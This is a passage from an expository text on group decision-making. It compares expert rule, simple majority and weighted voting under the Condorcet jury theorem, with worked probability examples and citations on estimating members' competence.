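For simple majority, the ranking makes no difference. A member whose competence is equally likely to be anywhere between one half and 1 is right with probability 0.75 overall, and the members' competences are independent. The expected accuracy of the majority is therefore the same as in Condorcet's theorem with p = 0.75. For five members, this is

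10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ = 0.896,

and for nine members, the corresponding sum is 0.951.

| Members | Expert rule optimal | Simple majority optimal | Expert rule right | Simple majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 32% | 87.5% | 84.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 2% | 91.7% | 89.6% |
| 7 | 5% | below 1% | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| 9 | 0.9% | at most 0.02% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| 15 | below 0.01% | below 0.01% | 96.9% | 98.3% |

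In a group of nine, the expert rule is more than forty times as likely as simple majority to be optimal, but it is very slightly less accurate. Simple majority's lead in accuracy grows in larger groups, because its error shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each added pair of members, while halving the expert's expected error requires roughly doubling the size of the group.

A simple majority can almost always lead to the best available decision even when it is almost never the optimal voting rule. In *One person, one weight*, Baharad, Nitzan and Segal-Halevi (2022) simulated large groups and found that the best weighted vote nearly always chose the same option as a simple majority.

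The expert rule's lead in small groups depends heavily on the assumption that competence can be anywhere up to 1. Under that assumption, the best of five members is right 92% of the time. If the question is hard and competences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.8, the expert rule is still slightly better in a group of three (72.5% against 71.8%), but in a group of five it is right 75.0% of the time and simple majority 76.5%. All the figures for the expert rule also depend on the group correctly identifying its best member, and a group that picks the wrong one will do worse.

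### How the spread of competence changes the result

In 2002, Berend and Sapir varied the distribution of members' competence by setting the chance that a member's competence is below x to (2x − 1)^α. Competences are spread evenly if α = 1. If α is small, most members are barely better than a coin flip and a few are much better, while if α is large, nearly all members are right nearly all the time.

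The expected accuracies follow from the same formula. A member's average competence is 1 − 1/(2(α + 1)). The chance that all n members are below x is (2x − 1)^(αn), so the best of n members is like a single draw with αn in place of α, and the expert rule's expected accuracy is 1 − 1/(2(αn + 1)). Combined with Berend and Sapir's simulated probabilities of being optimal, this gives the following figures for five members:

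| α | Average competence | Expert rule optimal | Simple majority optimal | Expert rule right | Simple majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 74% | 0% | 77.8% | 68.3% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 48% | 0% | 85.7% | 79.0% |
| 1 | 75% | 20% | 2% | 91.7% | 89.6% |
| 1.5 | 80% | 10% | 5% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 83% | 5% | 7% | 95.5% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 88% | 2% | 13% | 96.9% | 98.4% |
| 10 | 95% | 0% | 40% | 99.0% | 99.9% |

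Simple majority becomes more accurate than the expert rule at an α of just under 1.5, and more likely than the expert rule to be optimal at about 1.8.

The case for the expert rule is strongest in the first row, where talent is rare. There the rule is right almost ten percentage points more often than simple majority. With this distribution, a majority of the whole group does not become more accurate than the best member until the group has more than a hundred members.

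Simple majority is favoured when the members' weights are close to equal in proportion, not by high average competence in itself. In Sapir's exponential model, multiplying everybody's log-odds by the same factor can raise average competence as close to 100% as one likes. This leaves every comparison between two sides unchanged, so the expert rule is still optimal for 31% of groups of five. In Berend and Sapir's family, raising α adds about the same amount to everyone's log-odds, which makes the weights more nearly equal in proportion and so favours simple majority.

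Berend and Sapir write in their abstract that the expert rule is far more likely to be optimal for any value of α, but this is true only if the group is large enough. In their simulations with α = 100 and seven members, simple majority has a 49% chance of being optimal and the expert rule has practically none.

Their 2006 paper examines how much such results can vary. Under some distributions, the expert rule's probability of being optimal approaches 1 as the group grows, because weights are so unequal that the largest usually exceeds the sum of all the others. Under other distributions, it can fall towards zero arbitrarily fast. The range is narrower for simple majority, whose probability of being optimal shrinks at least exponentially with group size unless all members are equally competent.

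### Between one expert and everyone

A group that knows its ranking need not choose between one person and everybody. Berend and Sapir, in *Between the expert and majority rules*, analyse two families of intermediate rules:

- Under a restricted majority rule of order k, the k most competent members vote with equal weights and the others have no vote. Order 1 is the expert rule, and order n is simple majority.
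- Under a balanced expert rule of order k, the best member decides unless the next k − 1 members all disagree.

The two rules of order 3 are the same, because if the other two of the top three members agree against the best one, they form a majority.

With exponential log-odds, the expert rule is more likely to be optimal than any other rule in either family, whatever the size of the group. In a group of nine, it is optimal 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a majority of the top three. But a rule that is optimal more often can still have lower expected accuracy. When the competences of five members are drawn from a uniform distribution, the balanced expert rule of order 4, with weights of 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, is right 93.2% of the time on average. A majority of the top three is right 92.2% of the time, the expert rule 91.7% and simple majority 89.6%. The expert rule is the second most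 likely of the seven possible rules to be optimal, but only simple majority is less accurate.

The advantage of a small vote grows with the size of the pool. If u stands for 2p − 1, a majority of three is right with probability ½ + ¼(u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − u₁u₂u₃). Inserting the average values for the top three of n evenly spread members gives an expected accuracy of

½ + 3(n − 1)/(4(n + 1)) − n(n − 2)/(4(n + 1)(n + 3)).

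The top three of nine members are right 96.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the best member alone and 95.1% for all nine. A majority of the whole group becomes more accurate than the top three only once the group has 21 members. These figures count against a strict expert rule, but they support the idea behind it, that leaving out weaker members can make a group more accurate.

A restricted majority, which counts only the votes of the top k members, is the best rule if those members are similarly competent and the rest are much weaker. Suppose three members are each right 80% of the time and two are right 60% of the time. If the top three split two to one, the majority leads by one member's log-odds weight, which is 1.39. The two weaker members have a combined weight of 0.81, so their votes should never change the result. A majority of the top three is right 89.6% of the time, compared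 with 86.9% for a majority of all five and 80% for one of the best members alone.

The balanced expert rule suits a group with one outstanding member. *Ranking of Weighted Majority Rules* (Berend, Chernyavsky and Sapir, 2008) describes six members whose probabilities of being right are 0.98, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. A majority of the top three would be right 95.4% of the time, less often than the best member alone. Here the balanced expert rule lets the best member decide unless the next four all disagree, which raises accuracy from 98.0% to 98.3%.

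Paroush (1997), in *Order relations among efficient decision rules*, identifies an "almost expert rule" as the second-best choice when the expert rule is optimal. In a group of five, this means overruling the expert only if all four others disagree. For the expert at 90% with five colleagues at 60%, the rule lowers accuracy by 0.14 percentage points compared with following the expert alone, and with a sixth colleague it raises accuracy by 0.10 points. The loss can be larger in a group of three, where the rule is the same as simple majority because two people are enough to overrule the expert. When Ana is right 90% of the time and Ben and Cleo 70%, it lowers accuracy by 3.2 points.

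The right order k is easier to find for balanced expert rules than for the other family. Berend and colleagues prove that the accuracy of balanced expert rules rises with k up to some point and then falls, so a group can keep raising k until the next step no longer helps.

Majority rules restricted to the most competent members can rank in any order of accuracy. Whether adding the next two members improves such a rule depends on the product of their odds of being right. Adding the second and third members improves on the best member alone if their product exceeds the best member's odds. If the top three have odds a, b and c, adding the fourth and fifth helps if their product exceeds (ab + ac + bc)/(a + b + c). When the top three are each right 80% of the time, this threshold is 4, so two equally competent newcomers help only if each is right more than two-thirds of the time.

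The threshold falls as the committee grows, so adding voters can first lower accuracy and then raise it. Suppose Ana, who is right 90% of the time, has six colleagues who are each right 70% of the time. A majority of three is right 86.8% of the time, a majority of five 89.0% and a majority of all seven 91.1%. A group that added two voters to Ana, saw accuracy drop and went back to following her alone would miss the most accurate option, a majority of all seven. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes earlier research showing that majority accuracy can decline at first as a group expands if the additional voters are much less competent.

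In very large populations, a majority vote among the most competent members is most accurate when it includes many more people than a single expert. Revel and colleagues consider a population whose competences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half the people are worse than chance and the very best are almost never wrong. They find that even if the group can identify its best members perfectly, the most accurate committee contains between about 17% and 50% of the population, and they conjecture that the true share is close to a quarter.

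## The case for counting every vote equally

A group often does not know who its better judges are. Jurors, for example, have usually never seen one another decide a case. Feld and Grofman (1984) study equal votes in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members* because competence is often unknown and weighting votes by it is often impractical. Equal votes can also be the most accurate choice when a group knows too little to tell which members judge better.

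### When nothing tells the members apart

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo know that one of them is right 90% of the time and the other two 70%, but don't know which one is the better judge. If they appoint any one of themselves as the expert, they can expect that person to be right 76.7% of the time, the average of the three rates. A simple majority is right 86.8% of the time, whoever the better judge is.

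The argument for the general case has two steps. First, this group learns exactly as much from a vote in which only Ben favours option a as from one in which only Cleo does, so the best decision depends only on how many people chose each option. Second, the larger side is the better bet as long as nobody is worse than chance. If only a minority is right, switching one more member from wrong to right multiplies the pattern's probability by that member's odds of being right, p/(1 − p), which are at least 1. Switching members until a majority is right therefore never makes the pattern less likely. In the group of three, exactly two members are right 42.7% of the time and exactly one is right 12.3% of the time, so a 2–1 majority is right in about 78% of such votes.

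If the group treats its members' competences as independent draws from one distribution, the problem reduces to Condorcet's case of equal competence. His result then requires only that the average competence exceed one half.

Any information that distinguishes the members can break the symmetry. A reliable ranking of their competence is enough, and in small groups it can make the expert rule more accurate than a vote. The votes themselves also help, because Grofman and colleagues report a theorem of Feld's that how often members agree with the majority indicates their competence. A teacher could therefore roughly grade a true-false exam without an answer key. In the group of three, Ana would side with the majority 87% of the time, and Ben and Cleo 79% each. The symmetry argument is therefore strongest for strangers voting once, since a committee that has voted together for years could use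 its record to judge competence and would need some other reason to count votes equally.

### Unequal members and the average member

Equal votes can work well even when voters differ in competence. Feld and Grofman prove that if nobody is worse than chance, a majority is right at least as often as a member picked at random. They also prove that a majority is at least as accurate when competences are unequal as when they are equal with the same average. Three people who were each right 76.7% of the time would produce a correct majority 86.2% of the time, slightly less often than Ana's group. If they were instead right 100%, 80% and 50% of the time, which gives the same average, the majority would be right 90% of the time.

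If a little competence moves from a weaker member to a stronger one, the chance that both are right falls, and the chance that both are wrong falls by the same amount. The first change hurts the group when the other members favor the wrong answer by one vote, because two right votes would reverse the result. The second helps when the others favor the right answer by one vote, because two wrong votes would reverse it. If the others are no worse than chance, they are at least as likely to favor the right answer by one vote as the wrong one, so the shift makes the group no less accurate overall.

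People have a reason to accept equal votes when they join a group whose average competence is higher than their own. They will be right more often by accepting the majority's decisions than by deciding alone, provided nobody in the combined group is worse than chance. *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem* (2000) also compares the majority of a jury with a single juror picked at random. Neither comparison shows that a majority is right more often than an expert whom the group can identify.

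### When known competences still favour equal votes

If the group knows every member's competence, simple majority is the best rule only when the members are close enough in ability. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* (1986) states the requirement as inequalities between the members' log-odds weights. Berend and Sapir's test for a committee of eleven, in which the six weakest members oppose the five strongest, works for any group of 2s + 1 members. Simple majority is optimal exactly when

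sum of the s + 1 smallest weights ≥ sum of the s largest weights.

If the weakest possible majority should prevail over the strongest possible minority, every other majority should prevail too.

The condition becomes stricter as the group grows. Suppose the s + 1 weaker members are each right 70% of the time and the s stronger members share a higher competence. Simple majority is optimal only if that higher competence is at or below a limit. The limit was about 84.5% in Ana's group of three, and it falls to 78.1% in a group of five, 73.4% in a group of eleven and 70.4% in a group of 101.

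Simple majority may be almost as accurate as the best weighted vote even when a group doesn't meet the condition. Suppose a group of eleven has five members who are right 80% of the time and six who are right 70% of the time. When the five disagree with the six, the group should side with the five, because their combined odds of being right are 1,024 to 1, against about 161 to 1 for the six. Simple majority is wrong more often than right in these cases, but they are rare. Overall, it is right 96.4% of the time, compared with 80% for any of the best members alone and 96.6% for the best weighted vote, which requires knowing who the better members are.

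### Protection against the worst case

Another argument for equal votes assumes no knowledge of how people will vote. In *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) consider people choosing a voting rule for future yes-or-no decisions. They judge rules by responsiveness, the probability that the group's decision agrees with a given voter's choice.

The argument starts from the minimum requirement that a voting rule be robust. A rule is robust if, whatever the probability distribution over patterns of votes, at least one voter's responsiveness (the probability that they agree with the outcome) exceeds one half. If no voter's responsiveness exceeded one half, the group could do the opposite of what the rule prescribes, and every voter would get their way at least as often.

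The main theorem implies that a deterministic rule is robust exactly when it is a weighted majority rule with no negative weights and no possible ties. Such a rule is robust because the winning side always holds more than half of the total weight. The weighted average of the voters' responsiveness is therefore above one half under any distribution, so at least one voter's responsiveness must be above one half.

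Now add the requirement that the rule treat all voters alike. With an odd number of voters, only simple majority remains. Any other rule that treats voters alike must let the smaller side win some split. For instance, if nine people need six votes to make a change, a 5–4 vote for change fails. Suppose every vote splits this way and each voter is equally likely to be among the five. Each voter then gets their way only four times in nine, so everyone would be better off under the opposite rule. (A planner who knew that such votes were uncommon could still use the six-vote rule.)

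With an even number of voters, no rule that treats them alike is robust, because a tie leaves half of them disappointed. Giving the chair a casting vote, as the United States Senate does, restores robustness by treating one person differently.

The guarantee covers only one voter, who may be a different person under each distribution. Rule by a dictator is also robust, since the dictator always agrees with the outcome, and so is the expert rule if the expert is always the same person. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer equal votes to either of the other rules. It singles out simple majority only if someone has already decided, on other grounds, that the rule must treat everyone alike.

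The result also assumes that each voter's responsiveness is assessed under the same probability distribution. If voters may hold different beliefs, Nakada and colleagues show that only dictatorship is robust, because any voter other than the dictator could expect to be on the losing side every time.

Most importantly for a group looking for a correct answer, responsiveness measures how often the outcome matches a voter's choice, not how often it is correct. If all nine members are mistaken about a question, simple majority gives the group the wrong answer even though each member's responsiveness is 100%. The theorem is therefore good support for simple majority as a fair way to settle conflicting preferences, but weak support for it as a way to find the truth.

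### Large groups with unequal members

Condorcet showed that the majority in a large group is almost certain to be right when voters are equally competent and each is right more often than not. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, extend this result to any spread of competence. As independent voters join, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if average competence stays above one half by some fixed margin, and zero if it stays below one half by a fixed margin.

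In small groups, the majority can be wrong more often than right even when the members' average competence is above 50%. If one member is always right and the other two are each right 28% of the time, their average competence is 52%, but the majority is right only 48.2% of the time. The two weaker members outvote the third whenever they are both wrong.

If average competence is exactly one half, the majority of a large group can be right anywhere between about 39% and 61% of the time, depending on how competence is distributed. The upper limit comes from a case like an assembly of 1,001 in which 500 members are always wrong and each of the other 501 is right with probability 1 − 1/1,002. The average is exactly one half, and the majority is right only if all 501 are right, which happens about 61% of the time.

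Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, found how far above one half the average has to be. Their condition for the majority's accuracy to approach 100% is that

(average competence − ½) × √n

grows without limit as the number of members, n, increases. This is both necessary and sufficient for independent voters, provided that some fixed share of them are neither almost always right nor almost always wrong. The square root is there because of chance. The correct option's expected lead is 2n times the average edge over one half, while luck typically moves the lead by up to about √n votes. A majority is reliable only if the expected lead is much larger than that. With an average competence of 51%, it takes about 13,500 voters to produce a majority that is right 99% of the time.

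The committee whose i-th member is right with probability 50% plus 40%/i fails this condition, although every member is better than chance. A simple majority is right about 66% of the time with 101 members and 53% with 10,001, and its accuracy keeps falling towards 50% as the committee grows. The first member alone is right 90% of the time. Simple majority does badly here because thousands of nearly random votes outweigh a few informed ones.

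If competence falls more slowly, to 50% plus 40%/√i, the majority's accuracy levels off at about 94.5%. In the same group, a vote with log-odds weights would approach certainty, but very slowly. If competence falls more slowly still, such as to 50% plus 40% divided by the fourth root of i, simple majority also approaches certainty.

### What if the average voter is no better than chance?

Romaniega argues in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* that people invoke the theorem without enough reason to think its conditions hold. Romaniega treats voters' competences as unknown and models them as independent draws from a probability distribution. With probability 1, the majority's chance of being right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows if the distribution's mean is above one half, and approaches 0 if the mean is below one half. If the mean is exactly one half, the theorem's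 conclusion fails with probability 1.

The last case matters most to Romaniega, who regards a mean of one half as the natural starting point before anyone has evidence about the voters. If competences are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a tenth of the voters are right more than 90% of the time, but another tenth are right less than 10% of the time, and the two groups cancel out. The "miracle of aggregation", in which ignorant voters' errors cancel and the well-informed decide the result, therefore can't be expected here. Only about 3.5% of very large electorates drawn from this distribution have majorities that are right more than 90% of the time, and an equal share have majorities that are wrong that often.

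A good reply to the case of exactly one half is that it assumes too much knowledge about voters of whom we supposedly know nothing. If each voter's competence is drawn independently from a distribution with a known mean, the average competence of a large electorate is practically certain, but someone truly ignorant would also be unsure of the average. In Romaniega's own comparison, if all voters share a single unknown competence, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the theorem's conclusion holds with probability one half instead of zero.

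If members are right half the time on average and the group cannot tell which of them are more reliable, each vote is, as far as the group knows, as likely to be wrong as right. Every rule for combining the votes is then right half the time, so no other rule has an advantage over simple majority. An expert rule would do better only if the group could identify an expert.

Majority rule is harder to defend when voters' average competence is below one half. Even if voters are right 49% of the time on average, the majority of a huge electorate is right far less often than one voter picked at random. Supporters of majority rule therefore need evidence, which the theorem cannot provide, that voters are better than chance on the kind of question at hand. Romaniega proposes giving everyone a weight of at least one and more competent voters a larger weight. Even a mostly incompetent electorate can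 then decide well if some voters are better than chance and the weights track competence well enough, despite errors in measuring it.

### When one answer deserves more trust than the other

Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, argues that majority rule can fail even among equally competent experts who judge independently. In the paper's example, three lookouts on an island watch for sharks, which are in the water on 10% of days. Each lookout has a 5% chance of seeing a fin when there are sharks and never sees one when there are none. If one lookout reports a fin and the other two report nothing, the majority opinion is that the water is safe, even though there is certainly a shark.

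Each lookout is right 90.5% of the time, mostly because sharks are rare. A majority of the three is right slightly less often, 90.1%, because it reports a shark only if at least two of them see a fin. Fishermen who stayed ashore whenever any lookout reported a shark would be right 91.4% of the time.

Lahno generalises the example by proving that if one answer is stronger evidence than the other, a minority giving that answer can outweigh a majority giving the other, at least in a large enough group. Suppose a disease is as likely to be present as absent, and each of five doctors detects it in 70% of patients who have it and correctly rules it out in 90% of those who don't. A "yes" multiplies the odds of disease by 0.7/0.1 = 7, while a "no" divides them by 0.9/0.3 = 3. If two doctors say yes and three say no, the odds are 49 to 27 in favour of disease. Diagnosing the disease whenever at least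 two doctors say yes is right 94.4% of the time, compared with 91.4% for a simple majority.

This is a serious objection to requiring more than half of the votes for either answer, but not to counting votes equally. In both examples, only the number of people giving each answer matters. Lahno accepts that the correct calculation still amounts to comparing the number of votes with a threshold, which is one sighting for the sharks and two positive diagnoses for the doctors. This matches Nitzan and Paroush's result that unequal priors or stakes change only the required majority. Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* shows that a similar rule is best even when members report degrees of belief instead of votes.

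The shark example also depends on lookouts who nearly always miss a shark. If a shark were as likely to be present as absent, a lookout would be right 52.5% of the time, but a majority of a thousand lookouts would be right only half the time, because it would never report a shark. *The generalized homogeneity assumption and the Condorcet jury theorem* (2014) re-examines the theorem for voters whose competence exceeds one half only on average. The doctors are better than chance whether or not the disease is present, so a simple majority of enough of them would almost certainly diagnose correctly in either case.

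Lahno also doubts that majority rule deserves its standing in questions of truth. Democracy gives each person's interests a basic role in deciding what to do, but an opinion must be judged by whether it is true. The symmetry argument supports equal votes because the group cannot tell whose judgment is better, so it does not rely on that democratic principle. It supports a threshold of one half only if the group also has no reason to trust one answer more than the other. The fishermen do have such a reason, because they know a lookout can easily miss a shark but never reports one that isn't there.

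## Whether anyone can tell who is competent

The expert rule and weighted voting are better than simple majority only if the group knows how good its members are. For example, a panel of five might have one expert who is right 80% of the time and four other members who are each right 60% of the time. Simple majority would be right 75.2% of the time, the expert alone 80.0%, and a vote with log-odds weights 80.5%. Those weights let the expert decide unless all four others disagree. Perfect knowledge of everyone's competence would therefore raise this panel's accuracy by about five percentage points.

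Now suppose the panel knows that one member is better than the rest but has to work out who it is. If it picks the right person with probability r, and otherwise follows someone who is right 60% of the time, its accuracy is

0.8r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.6 + 0.2r.

This exceeds 75.2% only if r is above about 0.76, so a panel that is less than about 76% sure it has found its expert should vote.

### How long a test has to be

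The obvious way to find the expert is a test. All five members answer the same set of questions with known answers, and the panel then follows the top scorer, drawing lots to break ties. If errors on the test are independent, the binomial distribution gives the following results.

| Test questions | Chance that the top scorer is the expert | Top scorer's average test score | Top scorer's average competence |
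|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| 10 | 61% | 84.4% | 72.1% |
| 20 | 77% | 81.5% | 75.5% |
| 50 | 95% | 80.1% | 79.1% |

A test needs at least 19 questions for following the top scorer to be better than a simple majority. A radiologist could read 19 old scans in a morning, but a board that appoints a chief executive every six years would take more than a century to make 19 appointments.

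The table also shows that the top scorer's result overstates their accuracy. After ten questions, the top scorer has been right 84% of the time on average but will be right only 72% of the time from then on. Whoever comes first in a short test is probably good and probably also lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to later questions. A panel that took the 84% at face value would think following the top scorer was much more accurate than voting, when it is three percentage points less accurate.

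Real test scores are noisy too. *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* used a general-knowledge test of 30 questions. Scores on half the questions predicted which of two people would do better on the other half only 79% of the time. Some of the misses came from luck in the second half, so the figure understates how often the first half identifies the more knowledgeable person. Evaluators who saw no scores picked the higher scorer 65% of the time after reading one image description by each person, and 74% of the time after reading twelve.

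A panel can protect itself against a bad pick by letting the top scorer decide unless all four others disagree. If the top scorer is the expert, this is the best possible rule and is right 80.5% of the time. If not, it is right 66.1% of the time, compared with 60% for always following the top scorer. It becomes more accurate than simple majority after 11 test questions, while always following the top scorer takes 19.

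### Weights from a short record

A group can also use the scores to set each member's weight. Berend and Kontorovich (2015), in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, study a group that knows only how many of m test questions each member got right. A member who got k right has an estimated competence of p̂ = k/m.

They point out that no rule for combining votes and records is best for every possible set of competences. A group that ignored the records and always followed its first member would do as well as possible if that member happened to be outstanding, and badly otherwise. When that member is outstanding, no rule that has to learn from the records can always do as well.

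For short track records, the proposed weight is p̂ − ½. When p is close to one half, the log-odds weight is about 4(p − ½), so the two weights are nearly proportional. In the panel of five, the true competences give weights of 0.3 for the expert and 0.1 for each of the others, which lead to the same decisions as the log-odds weights.

These linear weights give too little weight to a nearly perfect member. If one member is always right and two others are each right slightly more than 75% of the time, the two have a combined weight just above the first member's ½. They therefore overrule that member whenever both are mistaken, which happens about one time in sixteen. Berend and Kontorovich conjecture that linear weights never reduce accuracy by more than that if the competences are known.

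With estimated competences, the cost can be much larger. The error bound for linear weights is

probability of error ≤ exp(−(8/n) × (sum of (p − ½)² over all members)²).

The bound holds even if the test has only one question, but for the panel of five it guarantees only that the error is below 97.4%. A member who gets the question wrong has a weight of −½, so the panel counts that member's vote for the opposite option. The panel would then be right 59.7% of the time, more than 15 percentage points worse than without the test.

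The alternative is to put the estimates directly into the log-odds formula, which gives each member the plug-in weight ln(p̂/(1 − p̂)). A member with a perfect record then gets infinite weight. In a five-question test, there is a 28% chance that at least one of the four weaker members gets everything right and so outvotes everyone with a less than perfect record. If two members with perfect records disagree, the sum of the weights is undefined, and Berend and Kontorovich count the decision as an error.

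They prove that plug-in weights work if the records are long enough. Every estimated weight is within ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each member's record satisfies

m × min(p, 1 − p) ≥ 3 × ((√(4ε + 1) − 1)/4)^(−2) × ln(4n/δ).

The factor min(p, 1 − p) is there because someone who is rarely wrong needs a long test to make enough mistakes to count. The probability of a wrong decision is then at most

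δ + exp(−(2Φ − εn)²/(8Φ)),

where Φ is the committee potential and ε must be smaller than 2Φ/n. For the panel of five with δ = 0.05, the condition requires more than 9,500 questions.

That is a worst-case guarantee, and plug-in weights become useful much sooner. In one of Berend and Kontorovich's simulations with five members, plug-in weights did better than the other rules once they were based on records of about 13 questions. But Berend and Kontorovich chose this group to make linear weights look as bad as possible, and one of its members was right 99.97% of the time. When they drew competences uniformly between 0 and 1, plug-in weights needed about 60 questions to overtake linear ones.

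A Bayesian version avoids infinite weights. It starts from an assumption about how competence is distributed before anyone takes the test, in the form of a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The weight is

ln((α + k)/(β + m − k)),

as if each member had already answered α questions correctly and β incorrectly. With α = β = 1, which makes every competence between 0 and 1 equally likely, a perfect score on five questions gives a weight of ln 6, or 1.79, and a perfect score on ten gives 2.40. Given the record, the member's next answer is right with probability (α + k)/(α + β + m), and the weight is the log-odds of that probability. Berend and Kontorovich prove that no other rule makes fewer errors on average over the assumed distribution.

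The method's accuracy depends on that assumption, however. Setting α = β = 1 means assuming that a member is as likely to be worse than chance as better, so after one question the panel again reverses the votes of those who got it wrong and is right 59.7% of the time. If the panel instead assumes that every competence between one half and 1 is equally likely, a correct answer gives a weight of 1.25 and a wrong one 0.69, and the panel is right 75.1% of the time, almost exactly as often as under simple majority. A sensible method should perform about as well as simple majority when there is hardly any evidence about who is better.

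### What wrong weights cost

Errors in estimates of competence do surprisingly little harm if the estimates are right on average. *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves two results about this.

A group can use its estimates of members' competence to calculate how often its weighted vote should be right. This calculation is correct on average if true competences vary independently around the estimates. Once the weights are fixed, each pattern of votes leads to a fixed decision. The group's accuracy is then a sum of terms, each containing any member's competence only once, so overestimates and underestimates cancel on average.

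The other result limits how much accuracy the group loses by not knowing the true competences. If A is the accuracy it expects and each true competence lies within d of its estimate, then

loss ≤ ((1 − A)/2) × sum of d/(1 − p̂) over all members.

For the panel of five, with every estimate off by at most five points, the limit on the loss in accuracy is 7.3 percentage points. But even if every true competence is exactly five points above or below its estimate, knowing the true values would improve accuracy by only 0.6 points, because most of the errors in the weights never change a decision.

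Both results require that the estimates be unbiased in a demanding sense. Among members whom the group rates at 70%, for example, the average competence must be 70%. Raw test scores fail this requirement. A randomly chosen panel member who gets ten out of ten has an 82% chance of being the expert, so the member's expected competence is 76%, not the 100% given by the raw score. Bayesian estimates meet the requirement if the assumed distribution is correct.

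Bai and colleagues also find in simulations that overestimating a member usually lowers accuracy more than underestimating one, because an overrated member has more influence. In the panel of five, this is true of the weaker members but not of the expert. Ignoring a weaker member lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, but rating one at 95% gives that person more weight than everyone else combined and lowers accuracy to 60%. Overrating the expert can lower accuracy by only half a point, whereas rating the expert below about 69% turns the weighted vote into a simple majority and lowers accuracy by more than five points.

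### Judging competence without an answer key

Many groups never find out whether they were right. A jury that convicts, for example, rarely gets a definitive answer. But if members' errors are independent, you can learn something about their competence from their votes alone, just as a teacher can roughly grade an exam without an answer key by comparing the students' answers.

Two members agree if both are right or both are wrong. Writing p and q for their competences, the probability of agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which can be rearranged as

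2 × (probability of agreement) − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

In the panel of five, the expert agrees with each of the others 56% of the time, and any two of the others agree 52% of the time. Twice the agreement rate, minus 1, is therefore 0.12 for pairs that include the expert and 0.04 for pairs that don't. For the expert and any two others, (2p − 1)² = 0.12 × 0.12/0.04 = 0.36, where p is the expert's competence. So p is 0.8 or 0.2, and we can calculate this without knowing any of the correct answers.

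You can't tell from the votes alone whether someone's competence is 0.8 or 0.2. Replacing everyone's competence p with 1 − p would produce the same patterns of agreement, so the group must assume something that rules out the reversed values. It also needs many votes, because it has to distinguish an agreement rate of 56% from one of 52%, and a rate based on 625 questions still has a standard error of two percentage points.

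In 1983, Grofman and Feld proposed a simpler method, which is to score everyone against the majority's decision. In the panel of five, the expert would side with the majority 76.2% of the time and the others 70.2%. Log-odds weights based on these figures are too equal, so they reproduce simple majority no matter how many past votes the panel has on record.

Baharad, Goldberger and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Condorcet*, improve on this by repeating the process:

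1. Start with a guess at each member's competence, such as the rate of agreement with the majority.
2. Use these competences to calculate the probability that each option is correct on every past question.
3. Re-estimate each member's competence as the average probability that the member's answers were correct.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

In their example, five voters with competences of 0.46, 0.54, 0.92, 0.20 and 0.92 answer ten questions. The majority is right on only six. The last voter gets all ten right, but scoring against the majority gives that voter an estimated competence of 0.6. The repeated procedure ends with estimates of 0.45, 0.65, 0.83, 0.18 and 0.91, and the vote weighted using these estimates is right on all ten.

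Baharad and colleagues also simulated large groups whose competences were spread between 0 and 1, assuming only that a unanimous vote was more likely to be right than wrong. With 100 past questions, the procedure was right about 94% of the time, about 25 percentage points more often than simple majority. This case favours weighting because nearly half of the voters are worse than chance and the procedure can learn to reverse their votes. Most of its errors came from getting the competences backwards, which makes every answer wrong.

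The method is a version of one that the statisticians Dawid and Skene published in 1979. In its general form, according to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), each person has a separate probability of giving each possible wrong answer to each kind of question. With two options, each person has two probabilities, which can describe the radiologist who recognises tumours far more reliably than healthy scans. The version with one probability per person corresponds to competence as defined here.

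A single rating may not be enough to describe a person's competence, which can vary with the type of question. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, describe workers who answer two types of question. One group is right 80% of the time on the first type and guesses on the second, and the other group does the reverse. Majority voting is better than the Dawid–Skene method here, because any single rating gives people influence on questions where they are only guessing. Even when the correct answers are known, a person's record on one type of question can likewise mislead about their competence on another.

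If the correct answers aren't available, experts can still be rated by how often they agree with a fallible judge, a method Abramowitz and Mattei (2022) consider in *Distributed Weighting of Experts*. Their panel has competences of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, so the best rule is to follow the last member, who is right 90% of the time. Weights based on agreement with a judge who is right only 60% of the time would make the panel right 89.8% of the time, compared with 82% for simple majority. This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the panel's and that the agreement rates are known exactly, which would take a very long record.

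### When members share a mistake

All of these methods treat agreement as a sign of competence, and they fail when members agree for some other reason. Suppose the expert sits with two members who are each right 60% of the time but rely on the same source and always vote alike. Each of them agrees with the expert 56% of the time, and they agree with each other 100% of the time. The formula gives (2p − 1)² = 0.12 × 1/0.12 = 1 for each of the two who vote alike, and 0.12 × 0.12/1 = 0.0144 for the expert. It therefore estimates that the pair are always right and that the expert is right 56% of the time. More votes would make the group more confident in these wrong estimates.

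Medical researchers face the same problem when they estimate the accuracy of tests for diseases that no test detects perfectly. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed independent errors overestimated the share of sick patients those two tests detect, typically by about nine percentage points and in some cases by almost 40.

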